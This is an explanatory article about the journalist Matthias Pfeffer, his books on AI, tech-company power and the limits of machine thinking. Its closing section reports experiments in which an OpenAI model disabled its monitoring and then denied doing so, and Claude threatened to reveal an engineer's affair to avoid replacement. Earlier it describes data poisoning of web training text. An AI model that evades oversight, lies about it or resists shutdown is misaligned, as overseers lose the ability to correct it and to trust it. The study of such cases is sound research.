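# Matthias Pfeffer: From Television Journalism to the Critique of AI and Digital Power

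## Who is Matthias Pfeffer, and how did he come from television to AI?

Matthias Pfeffer, born in 1961, is a German journalist, television producer and author who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) and democracy. He studied philosophy, reported from wars and ran the production company FOCUS TV for 20 years. Since 2020 he has published three books on AI: one alone, one with the lawyer Paul Nemitz, and one with Nemitz and the computational social scientist Jürgen Pfeffer. He also directs the Council for European Public Space, a non-profit he founded in 2023. Most biographical facts about him come from profiles that he or his hosts supplied, which are consistent on the outline of his career but leave several dates unclear.

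### Philosophy and war reporting

Pfeffer studied philosophy under Herbert Schnädelbach, a student of the social philosopher Theodor W. Adorno and a professor in Hamburg from 1978 to 1993. Schnädelbach worked on reason and rationality, and on how people can test one another's claims in argument. After Schnädelbach's death, his former student Bertzbach (2024) recalled in *Ich freue mich, wenn es regnet, denn …!* his view that a description of the world cannot by itself determine what people ought to do, so anyone who draws such a conclusion is personally responsible for it.

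Pfeffer went from philosophy into war reporting. Medientage's *Matthias Pfeffer*, a first-person career summary he wrote for a German media conference, lists Yugoslavia, Iraq, Somalia and Russia, where he covered a coup. Reimagine Europa's *Matthias Pfeffer*, a profile from an organisation that counts him among its experts, adds the fall of the Berlin Wall and the Gulf War, which is probably the same assignment as Iraq. Neither profile names the employers he reported for or gives the years.

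### FOCUS TV

Pfeffer then became the founding managing director and editor-in-chief of FOCUS TV, a production company in Munich. The company dates from 1995 and belongs to the publisher of the news magazine *Focus*, which is part of the media group Hubert Burda Media. FOCUS TV made magazine programmes, reports, documentaries, talk shows and documentary soaps for German television, and films for corporate clients. An undated entry in a Bavarian company database, Bayern International's *Focus TV-Produktions GmbH*, lists 60 employees in Munich.

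Pfeffer's two titles made him responsible for both the business and the journalism. Reimagine Europa credits him with overseeing numerous political documentaries and news programmes but names none. The only venture that the trade press links to him by name is a website for Focus Gesundheit ("Focus Health"), a pay-television channel that viewers received through the German platform Premiere. W&V's undated report *Focus TV expandiert* describes the site's launch. Pfeffer announced that he wanted to build the largest health portal on the web with video.

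The site opened with 200 clips from the channel's own programmes, each no longer than two minutes. It also had a three-dimensional atlas of human anatomy and articles on illnesses and treatments. Fifteen people worked for Focus Gesundheit at the time, and the German news agency dpa was already buying five videos a week. Advertising was supposed to cover the costs. Pfeffer planned a network in which partners could embed films and FOCUS TV would receive part of the revenue, as he did not want to tie himself to a single advertising seller.

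In *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026) attack social media companies for selecting texts and videos to maximise clicks on advertising. Matthias Pfeffer himself had once had to make a video site pay through advertising, though at a far smaller scale and with editorial staff choosing the clips.

### From producer to author

After FOCUS TV, Pfeffer moved to another production company, Meta Produktion, as managing director and shareholder. His own summary does not date the move or describe the firm. In 2019 he founded his own company, PfefferMedia, and began to work as a writer, consultant and producer. FEPS's *Matthias Pfeffer*, a profile by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies in Brussels, also mentions articles on AI and public debate for leading newspapers such as the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. He has also advised the European Broadcasting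 Union, the association of Europe's public broadcasters.

Pfeffer took up university posts after his first books came out. In 2022 he was a visiting professor of philosophy at the University of Bergamo in Italy, where he worked on the epistemology of AI, which covers what such systems can know, if anything, and what people can know by using them. In 2023 he began teaching at the Technical University of Munich on digitisation and democracy. Pfeffer mentions only the summer semester of 2023, but PublicSpaces' *Matthias Pfeffer*, a 2025 conference profile, lists the lectureship as continuing into 2024.

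Pfeffer does not explain in his career summary why he turned to AI, and his hosts' profiles of him give no explanation either. According to Dietz Verlag's information sheet for *Menschliches Denken und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), he had spent many years on AI and written about it. That suggests his interest predates the first book, but the sheet gives neither a starting date nor a motive. Its questions about whether a machine can be autonomous at all and what AI does to human reason would at least be familiar to a philosophy student. The profiles do not link his turn to AI to any decay of the public sphere that he saw as a war reporter and television editor.

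The three books are:

- *Prinzip Mensch* (2020), with Paul Nemitz, on power, freedom and democracy in the age of AI. It reached the shortlist for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's political book award. The English edition, *The Human Imperative*, followed in 2023.
- *Menschliches Denken und Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Human Thinking and Artificial Intelligence", 2021), which Pfeffer wrote alone. It is a short book of 184 pages and a plea not to use AI without human thought.
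- *The Open Future and Its Enemies* (April 2026), with Jürgen Pfeffer and Paul Nemitz, on how free societies can avoid an "AI dictatorship". The German edition, Dietz Verlag's *Die offene Zukunft und ihre Feinde* (2026), came out in June.

The arguments of the first and third books belong to all their authors. It is easy to guess how they divided the work on the third, since Jürgen Pfeffer holds a chair in computational social science in Munich and Nemitz spent years as a senior official at the European Commission, but the table of contents does not credit any chapter to a single author.

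### Machine learning, language models and AGI

Most software follows rules that a programmer has written, and early AI did too. To sort vehicles, such a program would call anything with four wheels and an engine a car. Pfeffer and colleagues use a handwritten 5 to show where this approach fails. People recognise the digit even when it is smudged, broken or badly distorted, but nobody can write rules that cover every 5 anyone might draw.

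Machine learning replaces the rules with examples. In the book's illustration, a computer divides the picture of a digit into 28 by 28 fields and records the darkness of each as a number from 0 (white) to 255 (black). These 784 numbers enter the first layer of a neural network. Each "neuron" is a small calculation that multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on a signal that depends on the sum. The last layer has one output for each digit from 0 to 9, with a probability attached. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and when there are several of them, engineers speak of deep learning.

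At the start the weights are random, so the network's answers are no better than guesses. A person has labelled each training picture with the digit it shows. The training program compares the network's output with that label and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. After many such steps, the network also correctly identifies most handwritten digits that were not in the training set.

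The adjustable numbers, weights and biases together, are called parameters, and Pfeffer and colleagues put the total for their digit reader at 109,386. The figure fits a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Such a network has 784 × 128 + 128 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 109,184 weights, plus one bias for each of the 202 neurons behind the first layer. (The book's separate counts of 985 neurons and 109,120 connections are slightly too low for this. They would fit a network with nine outputs, one digit short. The slip does not affect the explanation.)

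Two features of the method matter for nearly everything Pfeffer has written about AI since, and one is its dependence on human work. A child who has seen one picture of a giraffe will recognize the animal at the zoo, while an AI system needs thousands of pictures labelled by people. Internet users do some of this labelling unpaid when they solve captchas, the picture puzzles that prove they are not bots. Doctors labelled hundreds of thousands of skin images for systems that now detect skin cancer better than a single human can. Pfeffer and colleagues consider this a great success, though one that relied on large sums of public research money.

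The other feature is opacity. Nobody wrote down rules for recognizing a 5. The network does it with 109,386 numbers, and even the people who built it can rarely tell why a particular picture produced a particular result. Computer scientists call such a system a black box. The opacity hardly matters when the system is reading a digit, but it matters much more when the decision is about a loan.

In a thought experiment by Pfeffer and colleagues, a bank trains a system on thousands of past loans, using everything it knew about the borrowers and whether they repaid. Their example is Gelsenkirchen, a city in western Germany where about 20 percent of adults have a negative credit rating. The system would probably pick up the link between the address and missed payments, and every applicant from the city would then start with a lower chance of a loan, including the large majority who would have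 repaid it. The bank's average results would improve, but individual applicants would lose out because of what their neighbours did, and could not learn why. This mechanism follows directly from the way such systems learn. It is also why Pfeffer and colleagues object to black boxes in public administration, where citizens have a right to reasons and a judge cannot review a decision that comes without any.

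Somebody also has to decide what the system should aim for. Social media companies train their recommendation systems to increase clicks and viewing time, and as a side effect users see more outrage. Pfeffer and colleagues argue that nobody can optimise anything without first deciding what is good. This resembles Schnädelbach's view that a description alone never yields an "ought", but the resemblance may be a coincidence, since the argument has three authors.

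A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the French system Mistral all run on LLMs. The principle is the same as with the digits, but the text provides the first round of labels. The network receives a passage and calculates a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the word that did come next more probable. To write an answer, the trained model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers usually train the model further, using human judgements about good and bad answers to steer its behaviour.

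This is hard because words depend on one another. Pfeffer and colleagues give the example of a man who puts his laptop on the table because "it" does not fit in his backpack. Readers know that "it" means the laptop, because tables do not go into backpacks, but they could not tell this from the grammar alone. A language model represents words as lists of numbers and recalculates them using the surrounding words, so that the numbers for "it" take in more from "laptop" than from "table". Language models need far more parameters for this than a digit reader does, from just under a billion to several hundred billion.

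They also need more text than any editor could check. One common source is Common Crawl, a collection of more than 70 billion web pages that grows every month. Pfeffer and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on "data poisoning" and conclude from it that someone who alters a fairly small number of web pages can change how the next generation of chatbots responds. They also assume that public relations firms and secret services already employ people to do this. This is plausible, but the experiment tested the method and doesn't show who is using it.

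Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or surpasses humans across most kinds of thinking, unlike a system that only reads digits or rates borrowers. There is no agreed test for it, so two people can look at the same model and disagree about how far away AGI is. The leading AI companies are spending enormous sums to get there. In early 2026, Pfeffer and colleagues thought that a fully autonomous AI superior to humans was still a long way off, but they did not rule AGI out. Their main warning is that an alliance between very rich companies and very powerful states would be enough to create an AI dictatorship, even without AGI.

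## What does Pfeffer say about the power of technology companies?

Pfeffer and his co-authors think the largest technology companies are dangerous because they hold several kinds of power at once, and each kind helps them gain more of the others. In 2020 they worried that these companies were escaping democratic control. By 2026 they believed that some of the companies had joined forces with politicians who want to do away with democracy.

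### The co-authors

Paul Nemitz, born in 1962, worked for the European Commission for 30 years. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, that he was the lead director for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. He also co-led the Commission's investigation into what Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance meant for Europeans. He now teaches at the College of Europe in Bruges and calls Matthias Pfeffer an old friend from his student days.

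Jürgen Pfeffer, born in 1976, worked at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States before he came to the Technical University of Munich. He studies polarisation, fake news and hate speech on social networks. According to Nemitz, he and Matthias Pfeffer are not related.

### Eight sources of power

In *Prinzip Mensch*, Nemitz and Pfeffer (2020) begin with the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as any chance to get one's own way in a social relationship, even against resistance. They then use the work of a later sociologist, Heinrich Popitz, to explain what technology adds. Whoever decides to build a nuclear power station sets the conditions of life for huge numbers of people, possibly for a very long time. Popitz concluded that controlling power in a modern society depends on controlling technology.

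The authors distinguish rule *through* technology, in which people use machines to dominate others, from rule *of* technology, in which machines would pursue their own aims. They consider the first a present problem and the second a possible future one.

The market and democracy normally keep a company in check, but both work only if people can inform themselves and decide freely. A company that can manipulate information, or the people who receive it, therefore weakens both.

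Nemitz and Pfeffer apply this to Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft, which they call GAFAM. Their name for the combination of technical, economic and political power in such companies is the digital-economic complex, with several variants. The sociologist Voß (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und technologische Macht*, hears an echo of the older phrase "military-industrial complex". The authors name eight sources of the complex's power:

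1. The companies are the richest and most valuable in the world.
2. They collect personal profiles and predict people's behaviour.
3. Their platforms grow more useful as more people join, and leaving becomes harder.
4. They lead in AI that ties many technical systems together.
5. They buy, copy or push out competitors with new ideas.
6. They influence politics.
7. They control the online public sphere and have power over journalism.
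8. They spread the belief that technology can do anything.

Google's search engine shows how the third source strengthens the others. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, describes search as a platform that brings together users, website operators and advertisers. Website operators want to appear in Google because users search there. Their pages make the search more useful, which attracts more users, and advertisers pay to reach those users. Revenue rises while the cost per user falls. A rival with equally good software would still start with fewer users, less advertising money and a higher cost per search.

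Each search can also add to what Google knows about a person. The advertising income pays for AI research, takeovers and lobbyists. Newspapers need the readers who reach them through search, so they depend on a company that competes with them for advertising. The belief that technology can do anything helps less directly, since politicians who share it have little reason to step in.

This explains why a dominant company is hard to dislodge, but it can still lose. Google had all these advantages when ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI took the lead in chatbots anyway. Pfeffer and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of the consumer market in 2025 at more than 80 percent. OpenAI had Microsoft's money behind it, though, so the newcomer did not win without help from inside GAFAM. (The three authors go too far when they write that Microsoft "effectively owns" OpenAI. After OpenAI's restructuring in October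 2025, Microsoft's stake was about 27 percent.)

In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, Nemitz and Pfeffer advised readers to watch OpenAI's language research closely. They explained why in a new foreword to the English edition, *The Human Imperative* (Nemitz and Pfeffer, 2023). People organise their thinking through language, they argued, so a company that runs a widely used language model gains a new kind of power. OpenAI had refused to publish its algorithms and training data, and Nemitz and Pfeffer feared that the public would come to rely on knowledge produced by rules it could not inspect.

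### How readers received the book

The Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to Germany's Social Democrats, shortlisted the German edition for its book award and later helped pay for the translation. Voß, who taught at Chemnitz University of Technology, called the book an inspiring and very important manifesto. He most liked its history of Silicon Valley's ideas and its practical proposals for European regulation.

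He also had many reservations. He thought well-informed readers would find little new, and he found no original position behind the many references to philosophers. In his view, AI was a side issue despite the subtitle. The authors barely dealt with the Chinese companies Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, which Voß already considered a mistake in 2021. He also thought they made too little of the economist Shoshana Zuboff's argument that personal data have become a new kind of raw material for capitalism.

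Two of Voß's objections concern the authors' own interests. He found the book very favorable to the GDPR, which Nemitz had helped to create, and in the chapter on the public sphere he noticed a journalist's loyalty to Germany's big media companies. Both are good reasons to check the analysis against other sources, though neither makes it wrong. Voß also saw a contradiction in how the authors describe technology companies' power as almost inescapable and then trust European regulation to contain it.

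### Power over what people want

In 2026 Pfeffer and colleagues return to Weber with a different emphasis, arguing that power today is above all the ability to manipulate what other people want so that they do not resist. A company collects data about people, combines the data into profiles and predicts what each person will do. It then uses recommendations and emotional messages to push people toward that behavior, which makes its predictions more likely to come true.

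The break with Weber is smaller than the authors suggest. His phrase "even against resistance" already covers cases in which nobody resists, and the political theorist Steven Lukes described power over people's wishes in 1974. A more serious problem is that such power is hard to recognise, since people who have been manipulated and people who simply agree may behave in exactly the same way. The authors respond that consent counts only if it is voluntary and based on reliable information. That standard is reasonable, but it does not establish how often companies violate it or how well their manipulation works.

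The evidence for some of Pfeffer's claims about technology companies is mixed. In 2020 Nemitz and Pfeffer wrote, citing a parliamentary inquiry, that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to substantially influence the Brexit vote. A few months later Britain's data protection regulator reported that the firm had not been involved in the referendum campaign, apart from some early inquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. In the 2026 book, the authors write that American court documents "show" that Facebook studied the harm it does to users and then dropped the research. The Reuters headline they cite uses the more cautious word "allege".

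### Dependence and the alliance with autocrats

Pfeffer and colleagues blame governments for much of the companies' rise. For 30 years, they argue, states subsidised the digital industry by hardly regulating it and by failing to enforce existing laws. Companies could gather massive amounts of personal data and buy start-ups before these became competitors. The industry also spends heavily on lobbying to keep regulation and enforcement weak. The authors put its lobbying budget in Brussels at 151 million euros, based on a 2025 count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

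Governments have also become dependent customers. In 2024 the German federal budget set aside 28.7 million euros for "digital sovereignty and sovereign tech" and 89 million for sovereign data infrastructure and AI. Microsoft received 204.5 million euros from the same budget for licences. For Europe as a whole, the authors put dependence on American technology at 80 percent in the introduction and write of "90 percent US dominance" of digital markets in chapter 5, but give no source for either figure.

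The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, illustrates this power better than the percentages do. The US government sanctioned him because of the arrest warrant against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Guillou then lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and he can no longer pay with Visa, Mastercard or American Express. The companies only had to comply with American sanctions for this to happen, whether or not they shared the government's political views.

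The authors believe that some companies now go well beyond compliance. They describe an alliance between technology billionaires and the authoritarian right, which they admit looks odd because one side promises a high-tech future and the other a return to the past. They explain that both want to take decisions about the future away from citizens. Autocrats present an idealised past as the model for the future, while AI systems calculate the future from old data.

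That comparison is rather loose, and the exchange of favours explains more. Governments get surveillance tools, and companies get contracts and fewer rules. Palantir, a data analysis company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, received early funding from the CIA and the military. The American immigration agency ICE now uses Palantir's software to find people for deportation. Elon Musk went into government and led a campaign of cuts in which, by the authors' estimate, 260,000 federal employees lost their jobs. Musk had promised savings of 2 trillion dollars and later claimed 160 billion.

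Other researchers also see a new kind of political power here. Atal, of the University of Glasgow, presents a forum of six essays on how billionaires such as Musk, Thiel, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg use infrastructure, political institutions and ideas to influence states. The essays stress how these men bypass state authority, while Pfeffer and colleagues are more concerned with what happens when they share that authority.

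Hendrix asked whether the far right was using the technology industry or the other way round. Nemitz did not choose, but he thought the worst was over. Donald Trump was doing badly in the polls, and Nemitz read the frequent mentions of democracy in a recent OpenAI paper as a sign that the industry was preparing for life after Trump. If he is right, at least some of these companies are in the alliance for its advantages and will leave when those end. That would make them less dangerous than convinced enemies of democracy, and the ideas in the book's second chapter would matter less than the authors think.

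### The ideologies of Silicon Valley

That chapter lists eleven doctrines, including transhumanism (the wish to overcome illness, ageing and death through technology), libertarianism, a new eugenics and a conservative Catholic movement. The authors think these doctrines share a contempt for human beings and a hostility to democracy. They also think the doctrines show what the philosopher Karl Popper called historicism, the belief that history follows a fixed course. People who believe this can justify almost any sacrifice, because they think resistance would only delay the inevitable.

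The case is strongest for the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement around the American programmer Curtis Yarvin. In 2008, under the pseudonym Mencius Moldbug, he published a long attack on democracy, which he wanted to replace with a state run like a company under a "CEO monarch". Thiel and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz put money into Yarvin's firm. In 2009, Thiel declared that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible.

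This proves sympathy and financial support, but not the authors' further claim that Yarvin's plan "has largely worked". The Trump administration has dismissed civil servants on a large scale, as Yarvin wanted, but he also wanted to abolish the press and the universities. The authors interpret the argument in Thiel's essay *The Straussian Moment* (2007), that liberal societies cannot understand religious violence, partly as advertising for Palantir. The business interest is real, but this interpretation also calls for caution because they quote several sentences from the essay without page references, which makes it hard to check.

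The weakest part is the account of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited time and money. According to Pfeffer and colleagues, its followers count every life equally and give the future more weight because they expect far more people to live then than now. By this reasoning, people should donate less to hungry countries and invest in AI companies that might one day end hunger. Pfeffer and colleagues add that such arguments can justify speeding up uncontrolled AI, and they make much the same charge against longtermism, a related view about our duties to future generations.

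Advocates describe their position differently. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, calls the long-term future one key moral priority among others and rejects the idea that a good outcome justifies harming people. Nick Bostrom comes closer to what Nemitz and Pfeffer attack. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he did calculate with enormous numbers of future lives, but he concluded that preventing human extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, which is nearly the opposite of a case for reckless acceleration. Nemitz and Pfeffer had cited him in 2020 among those who warn about uncontrolled AI.

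The authors also put people who openly disagree into one camp. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which they quote, Andreessen treats "existential risk", a central concern of longtermists, as an enemy idea. They also bring up Musk's cuts to American development aid when discussing effective altruism, although effective altruists have long funded the kind of health programmes that such aid supports.

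Their criticism still has some force. Anyone who adds up trillions of possible future lives can make almost any present suffering look small, and someone promoting a company could exploit that. Donors close to the movement also funded OpenAI and Anthropic early on, hoping to make AI safer, and both companies then joined the AI race. So the book describes a possible misuse of effective altruism fairly well, but not what the movement's advocates recommend.

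### From the alliance to an "AI dictatorship"

The book's central warning is about what its authors call an AI dictatorship, from which they fear there would be no way back. A few companies control the data, the computing centres and the channels through which people get their information. AI makes it cheap to watch and influence each person separately. Governments that want this ability protect the companies that supply it, and together they weaken the courts, media and elections that could stop them. Eventually, surveillance becomes so complete that opposition cannot form. The warning does not depend on a superintelligent machine or a shared philosophy.

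The first half of this chain largely describes the present. The concentration of cloud services in a few companies is well established, as are Palantir's government contracts and China's use of AI for surveillance. But the authors cite some of their evidence carelessly. In a passage about manipulated elections, they claim that deceptively realistic artificial posts make up more than half of the content on the internet. The study they cite is about machine translation, so the claim inflates the threat. They also make a harmless mistake in praising the International Court of Justice for dropping Microsoft's software, when their source is about the International Criminal Court.

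The second half is a prediction. No established democracy has yet become a dictatorship by this route, and Nemitz himself points to Poland and Hungary as countries where voters brought democratic governments back. But neither country had the kind of total surveillance the authors have in mind, so these cases don't show that a return would always be possible.

Nemitz told Hendrix that if lawmakers accept only harm they can already observe as evidence, laws on a fast-moving technology will regularly come too late. He thinks a serious danger that scientists can explain with good arguments should be enough. This is a strong argument when the damage might be permanent. Many people who worry about human extinction through AI reason the same way, but Pfeffer and colleagues largely dismiss talk of an imminent superintelligence as a diversion from the power that companies already have. They accept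 that losing control of the technology is also a real danger, but they don't clearly explain why foresight should count for so much more in one case than in the other.

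## Does Pfeffer think machines can think or escape human control?

Pfeffer believes that machines cannot think but that people could still lose control of them. These views are compatible because he and his co-authors define thinking by insight and experience, while control depends on what a system does. But several of their arguments against machine thinking fail, and mathematical results from autumn 2026 have overtaken one of their main forecasts.

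### The 2021 book

*Menschliches Denken und Künstliche Intelligenz* came out in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT. According to Dietz Verlag, Pfeffer asked in it whether a machine can be autonomous at all, and what to make of the idea that a superintelligence will one day replace human beings. He wanted people to face these questions before it was too late, and warned that a passive democracy risked being taken over by digital corporations, aided by intelligent machines.

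His boldest claim was that people do not understand how AI serves and dominates them, and that this confusion is *gewollt*, or intended. The publisher's summary leaves open who intends it. In 2026 Pfeffer and colleagues similarly accused companies of designing chatbots to write "I" and to announce that they are thinking so that users will trust the machine.

Their own example of ELIZA, a program that used simple rules to reply like a psychotherapist, complicates this. When the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum tested it in 1966, his secretary knew how simple it was but still asked him to leave the room while she confided in it. Her reaction alarmed Weizenbaum, who had not been trying to sell anything. So companies can exploit people's tendency to humanise machines, but they did not have to create it. Some of the confusion also comes from the technology, since even developers can rarely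 explain what a neural network does.

### Calculation, reasons and the body

The 2026 book's main argument against thinking machines starts from the fact that a language model only calculates which word is likely to come next. A person can believe or decide something for a reason and defend it against objections, and Pfeffer and his co-authors think no amount of calculation can become this kind of reasoning. They also deny that a machine can be truly autonomous, because autonomy requires insight and free self-determination. The book thus gives a clear answer to the question Pfeffer asked in 2021.

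But a brain looks much the same at this level of description. A biologist can describe it as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, without any mention of reasons, and nobody concludes from this that people have no reasons. To show that a language model merely calculates, the authors would have to know what its billions of parameters do together, and they themselves stress that nobody does.

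They are more persuasive about decisions that need a justification. When an official rejects an application, the reasons in the letter should be the ones that decided the case. A language model can write a convincing justification that played no part in its calculation. People also make up reasons afterwards, but a judge can question an official and hold him responsible.

The authors also argue that human reason depends on a living body. They draw on Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher in Heidelberg, and on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that people *see* the roughness of a surface. People combine their senses without effort and have to live with the consequences of their mistakes. They can learn a general rule from a single failure, whereas for an AI system a mistake is one more data point.

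This argument explains well why a chatbot's sympathy is not real sympathy, but it is less convincing for other kinds of thinking. It may apply only to what machines can experience, not to what they can work out. Developers already combine text with images and radar signals, which gives a system some contact with the world, and mathematicians reason about spaces that no body could enter.

### What Gödel and Turing proved

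Pfeffer and his co-authors believe that mathematics sets further limits that no AI can cross. They rely on two famous results from the 1930s.

Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which consist of axioms and fixed rules for deriving theorems. His first incompleteness theorem (1931) covers every system that is free of contradictions, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a computer program could list. In any such system there are arithmetical statements that its rules can neither prove nor refute. His second theorem adds that no such system can prove its own consistency, meaning its freedom from contradictions. (The authors wrongly conclude that consistency is therefore "unattainable". A system can be consistent without being able to prove it, and mathematicians can prove it from outside with other assumptions, as Gerhard Gentzen did for arithmetic in 1936.)

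The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and every input. Suppose such a tester existed. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the code of any program, uses the tester to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. If the programmer gives the contrary program its own code, the tester's prediction will be wrong whatever it is, so the tester cannot exist.

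Both results apply to every computer, including any future AI that runs on one. But they rule out much less than the authors suggest. Turing proved that no tester can be right about *all* programs. Many individual programs are easy to judge, and engineers can write software whose behavior they can prove. The authors also use the halting problem to explain why nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will always decide correctly. The main difficulty there is uncertainty about what will happen on the road, which a solution to the halting problem would not help with.

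In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Pfeffer and colleagues infer that more intelligence always means more errors, so a machine more intelligent than humans would also be more fallible. This does not follow. A chess player who never risks anything new will not improve, but a grandmaster still blunders less often than a beginner. The skin cancer systems they praise are another counterexample, since these beat a single human at the task.

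More importantly, the theorems show human superiority only if they don't apply to human thought. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replied that mathematicians had proved limits for machines, but nobody had proved that the human mind has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that a question that one machine cannot answer may be easy for another. The philosopher J. R. Lucas later argued that a person can always see the truth of a statement that a given machine cannot prove. But the person has to know that the machine's rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about a complicated system.

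The authors grant that all thinking, human or machine, is limited and fallible, so they can't use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to put people above machines. The theorems do refute the claim that AI will solve every problem, which the authors also attack.

### Can anyone calculate the future?

The "open future" of the book's title is the thesis that the future is neither fixed nor calculable and depends partly on what people decide. Two centuries ago the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every body, and so could calculate everything to come. The authors argue that quantum physics rules out such a calculation, because chance is part of nature. They add the philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that every birth brings someone into the world who can begin something new.

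Their best argument comes from Karl Popper. History depends on what people will discover, and anyone who could predict tomorrow's discovery in detail would already have made it today. But Popper wrote that this applies to both human scientists and calculating machines, so it gives people no advantage over AI. The argument also doesn't show that the future is undetermined, as the authors think it does, because something can be fixed even if no one can calculate it.

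Hardly anyone who uses AI needs to calculate the whole future. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day in three months, but their warnings for tomorrow are still useful. A bank makes money if its forecasts are right on average. In practice, the quality of the particular forecast matters, and the authors have better evidence about that. They cite a case from *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which a system seemed to detect Covid-19 in X-rays. The positive images came from adults and the negative ones from children, so the system had learned to tell adults from children. This failure has nothing to do with quantum physics, but it is a good reason to test a system properly before a hospital or a welfare office relies on it.

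### An average of human knowledge?

Pfeffer and colleagues write that language models have gathered humanity's knowledge but represent only its average, so innovation will remain out of AI's reach "for the foreseeable future". In chapter 3 they go further and claim that systems trained on averages can never match the innovative power of billions of different brains. They expected progress in language models to flatten out, with new versions mainly getting better at retrieving facts, like "Google on steroids". The English edition with these forecasts came out in April 2026.

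By August, Yuen (2026) was describing, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, his mixed feelings about an AI result on a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse*.

The conjecture is about optimisation problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. No one knows a fast way to solve large cases exactly, so programmers use approximations. The proof implies that for many of these problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation is "NP-hard", in the same class of difficulty as finding the exact solution. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known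 her. She complained that much of the AI's proof was unclear, but said it introduces a completely new construction.

A result from November is even harder to reconcile with the word "average". Since the 1960s, computer scientists had wondered how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers must grow with the size of the tables. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the method students learn takes about *n*³ steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. OpenAI's model proved that it is 9/4, so averaging those experts' beliefs would have given the wrong answer.

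Pfeffer and his co-authors wrongly infer a model's output from its training data. A model learns from everybody's texts, but it calculates probabilities for a specific context and can combine familiar pieces in ways nobody has tried. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which Pfeffer and his co-authors themselves describe, to reward models for correct answers, however unusual. DeepMind's game programs received the rules of chess and Go but no human games, played against themselves and then beat the best human players.

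Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string likely words together without understanding them. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Anthropic's models had just proved a more general form of the hypothesis, which is the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of code for a proof-checking program. A proof is a chain of reasons, and anyone can check that each follows from the last. Critics can still maintain that the machine does not understand its own proof, but if so, a lack of understanding is a poor guide to what machines can do.

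Part of their claim could still be right. People posed all these problems, and a program can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a pension reform is a success, because people first have to agree on what success would mean. Moshkovitz also thought the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics, and apparently nobody had understood it the day after its release. Finally, if billions of people take their ideas from the same few models, human thinking could become less varied even though the models are inventive. That fear is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that AI cannot innovate.

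### The AI paradox

Pfeffer and colleagues open their book with what they call the AI paradox. Companies and states are racing to build an AI that is superior to humans in all areas and acts autonomously. Whoever wins will have built something they cannot, by definition, control, and so will lose the power they were racing for.

A superintelligence is uncontrollable "by definition" only if "superior in all areas" includes outwitting every overseer and "autonomous" means that the system sets its own rules. But a system could be far better than people at science and medicine and still accept correction. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, whom the authors quote, called an "ultra-intelligent machine" the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nobody knows how to guarantee such docility, which makes the paradox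 a good argument against racing to build such a machine, but it does not prove that control is impossible. The authors are also inconsistent about this. They write in the introduction that democratically regulated AI would solve the problem of control, but in chapter 4 they call control of a superintelligence impossible.

They distinguish the alignment problem from the control problem. Alignment means making a system's goals and actions fit human values, intentions and laws. Control means keeping people able to correct or stop a powerful system, and it includes the political problem of how to govern the system's owners.

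They rely on Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for the technical side. If developers give a system a fixed goal, it cannot reach that goal once someone has switched it off, so preventing the shutdown is useful for almost any goal. The system does not need to be conscious or fear death to do this.

The book describes two experiments in which something similar happened. In 2024, researchers testing an OpenAI model planted a message in a file indicating that engineers were monitoring the model and might shut it down. The model issued commands to disable the monitoring program and, when asked about this, answered that it knew nothing. A year later, Anthropic let its model Claude find invented emails about an engineer who was going to replace it and was having an affair. Claude threatened to make the affair public.

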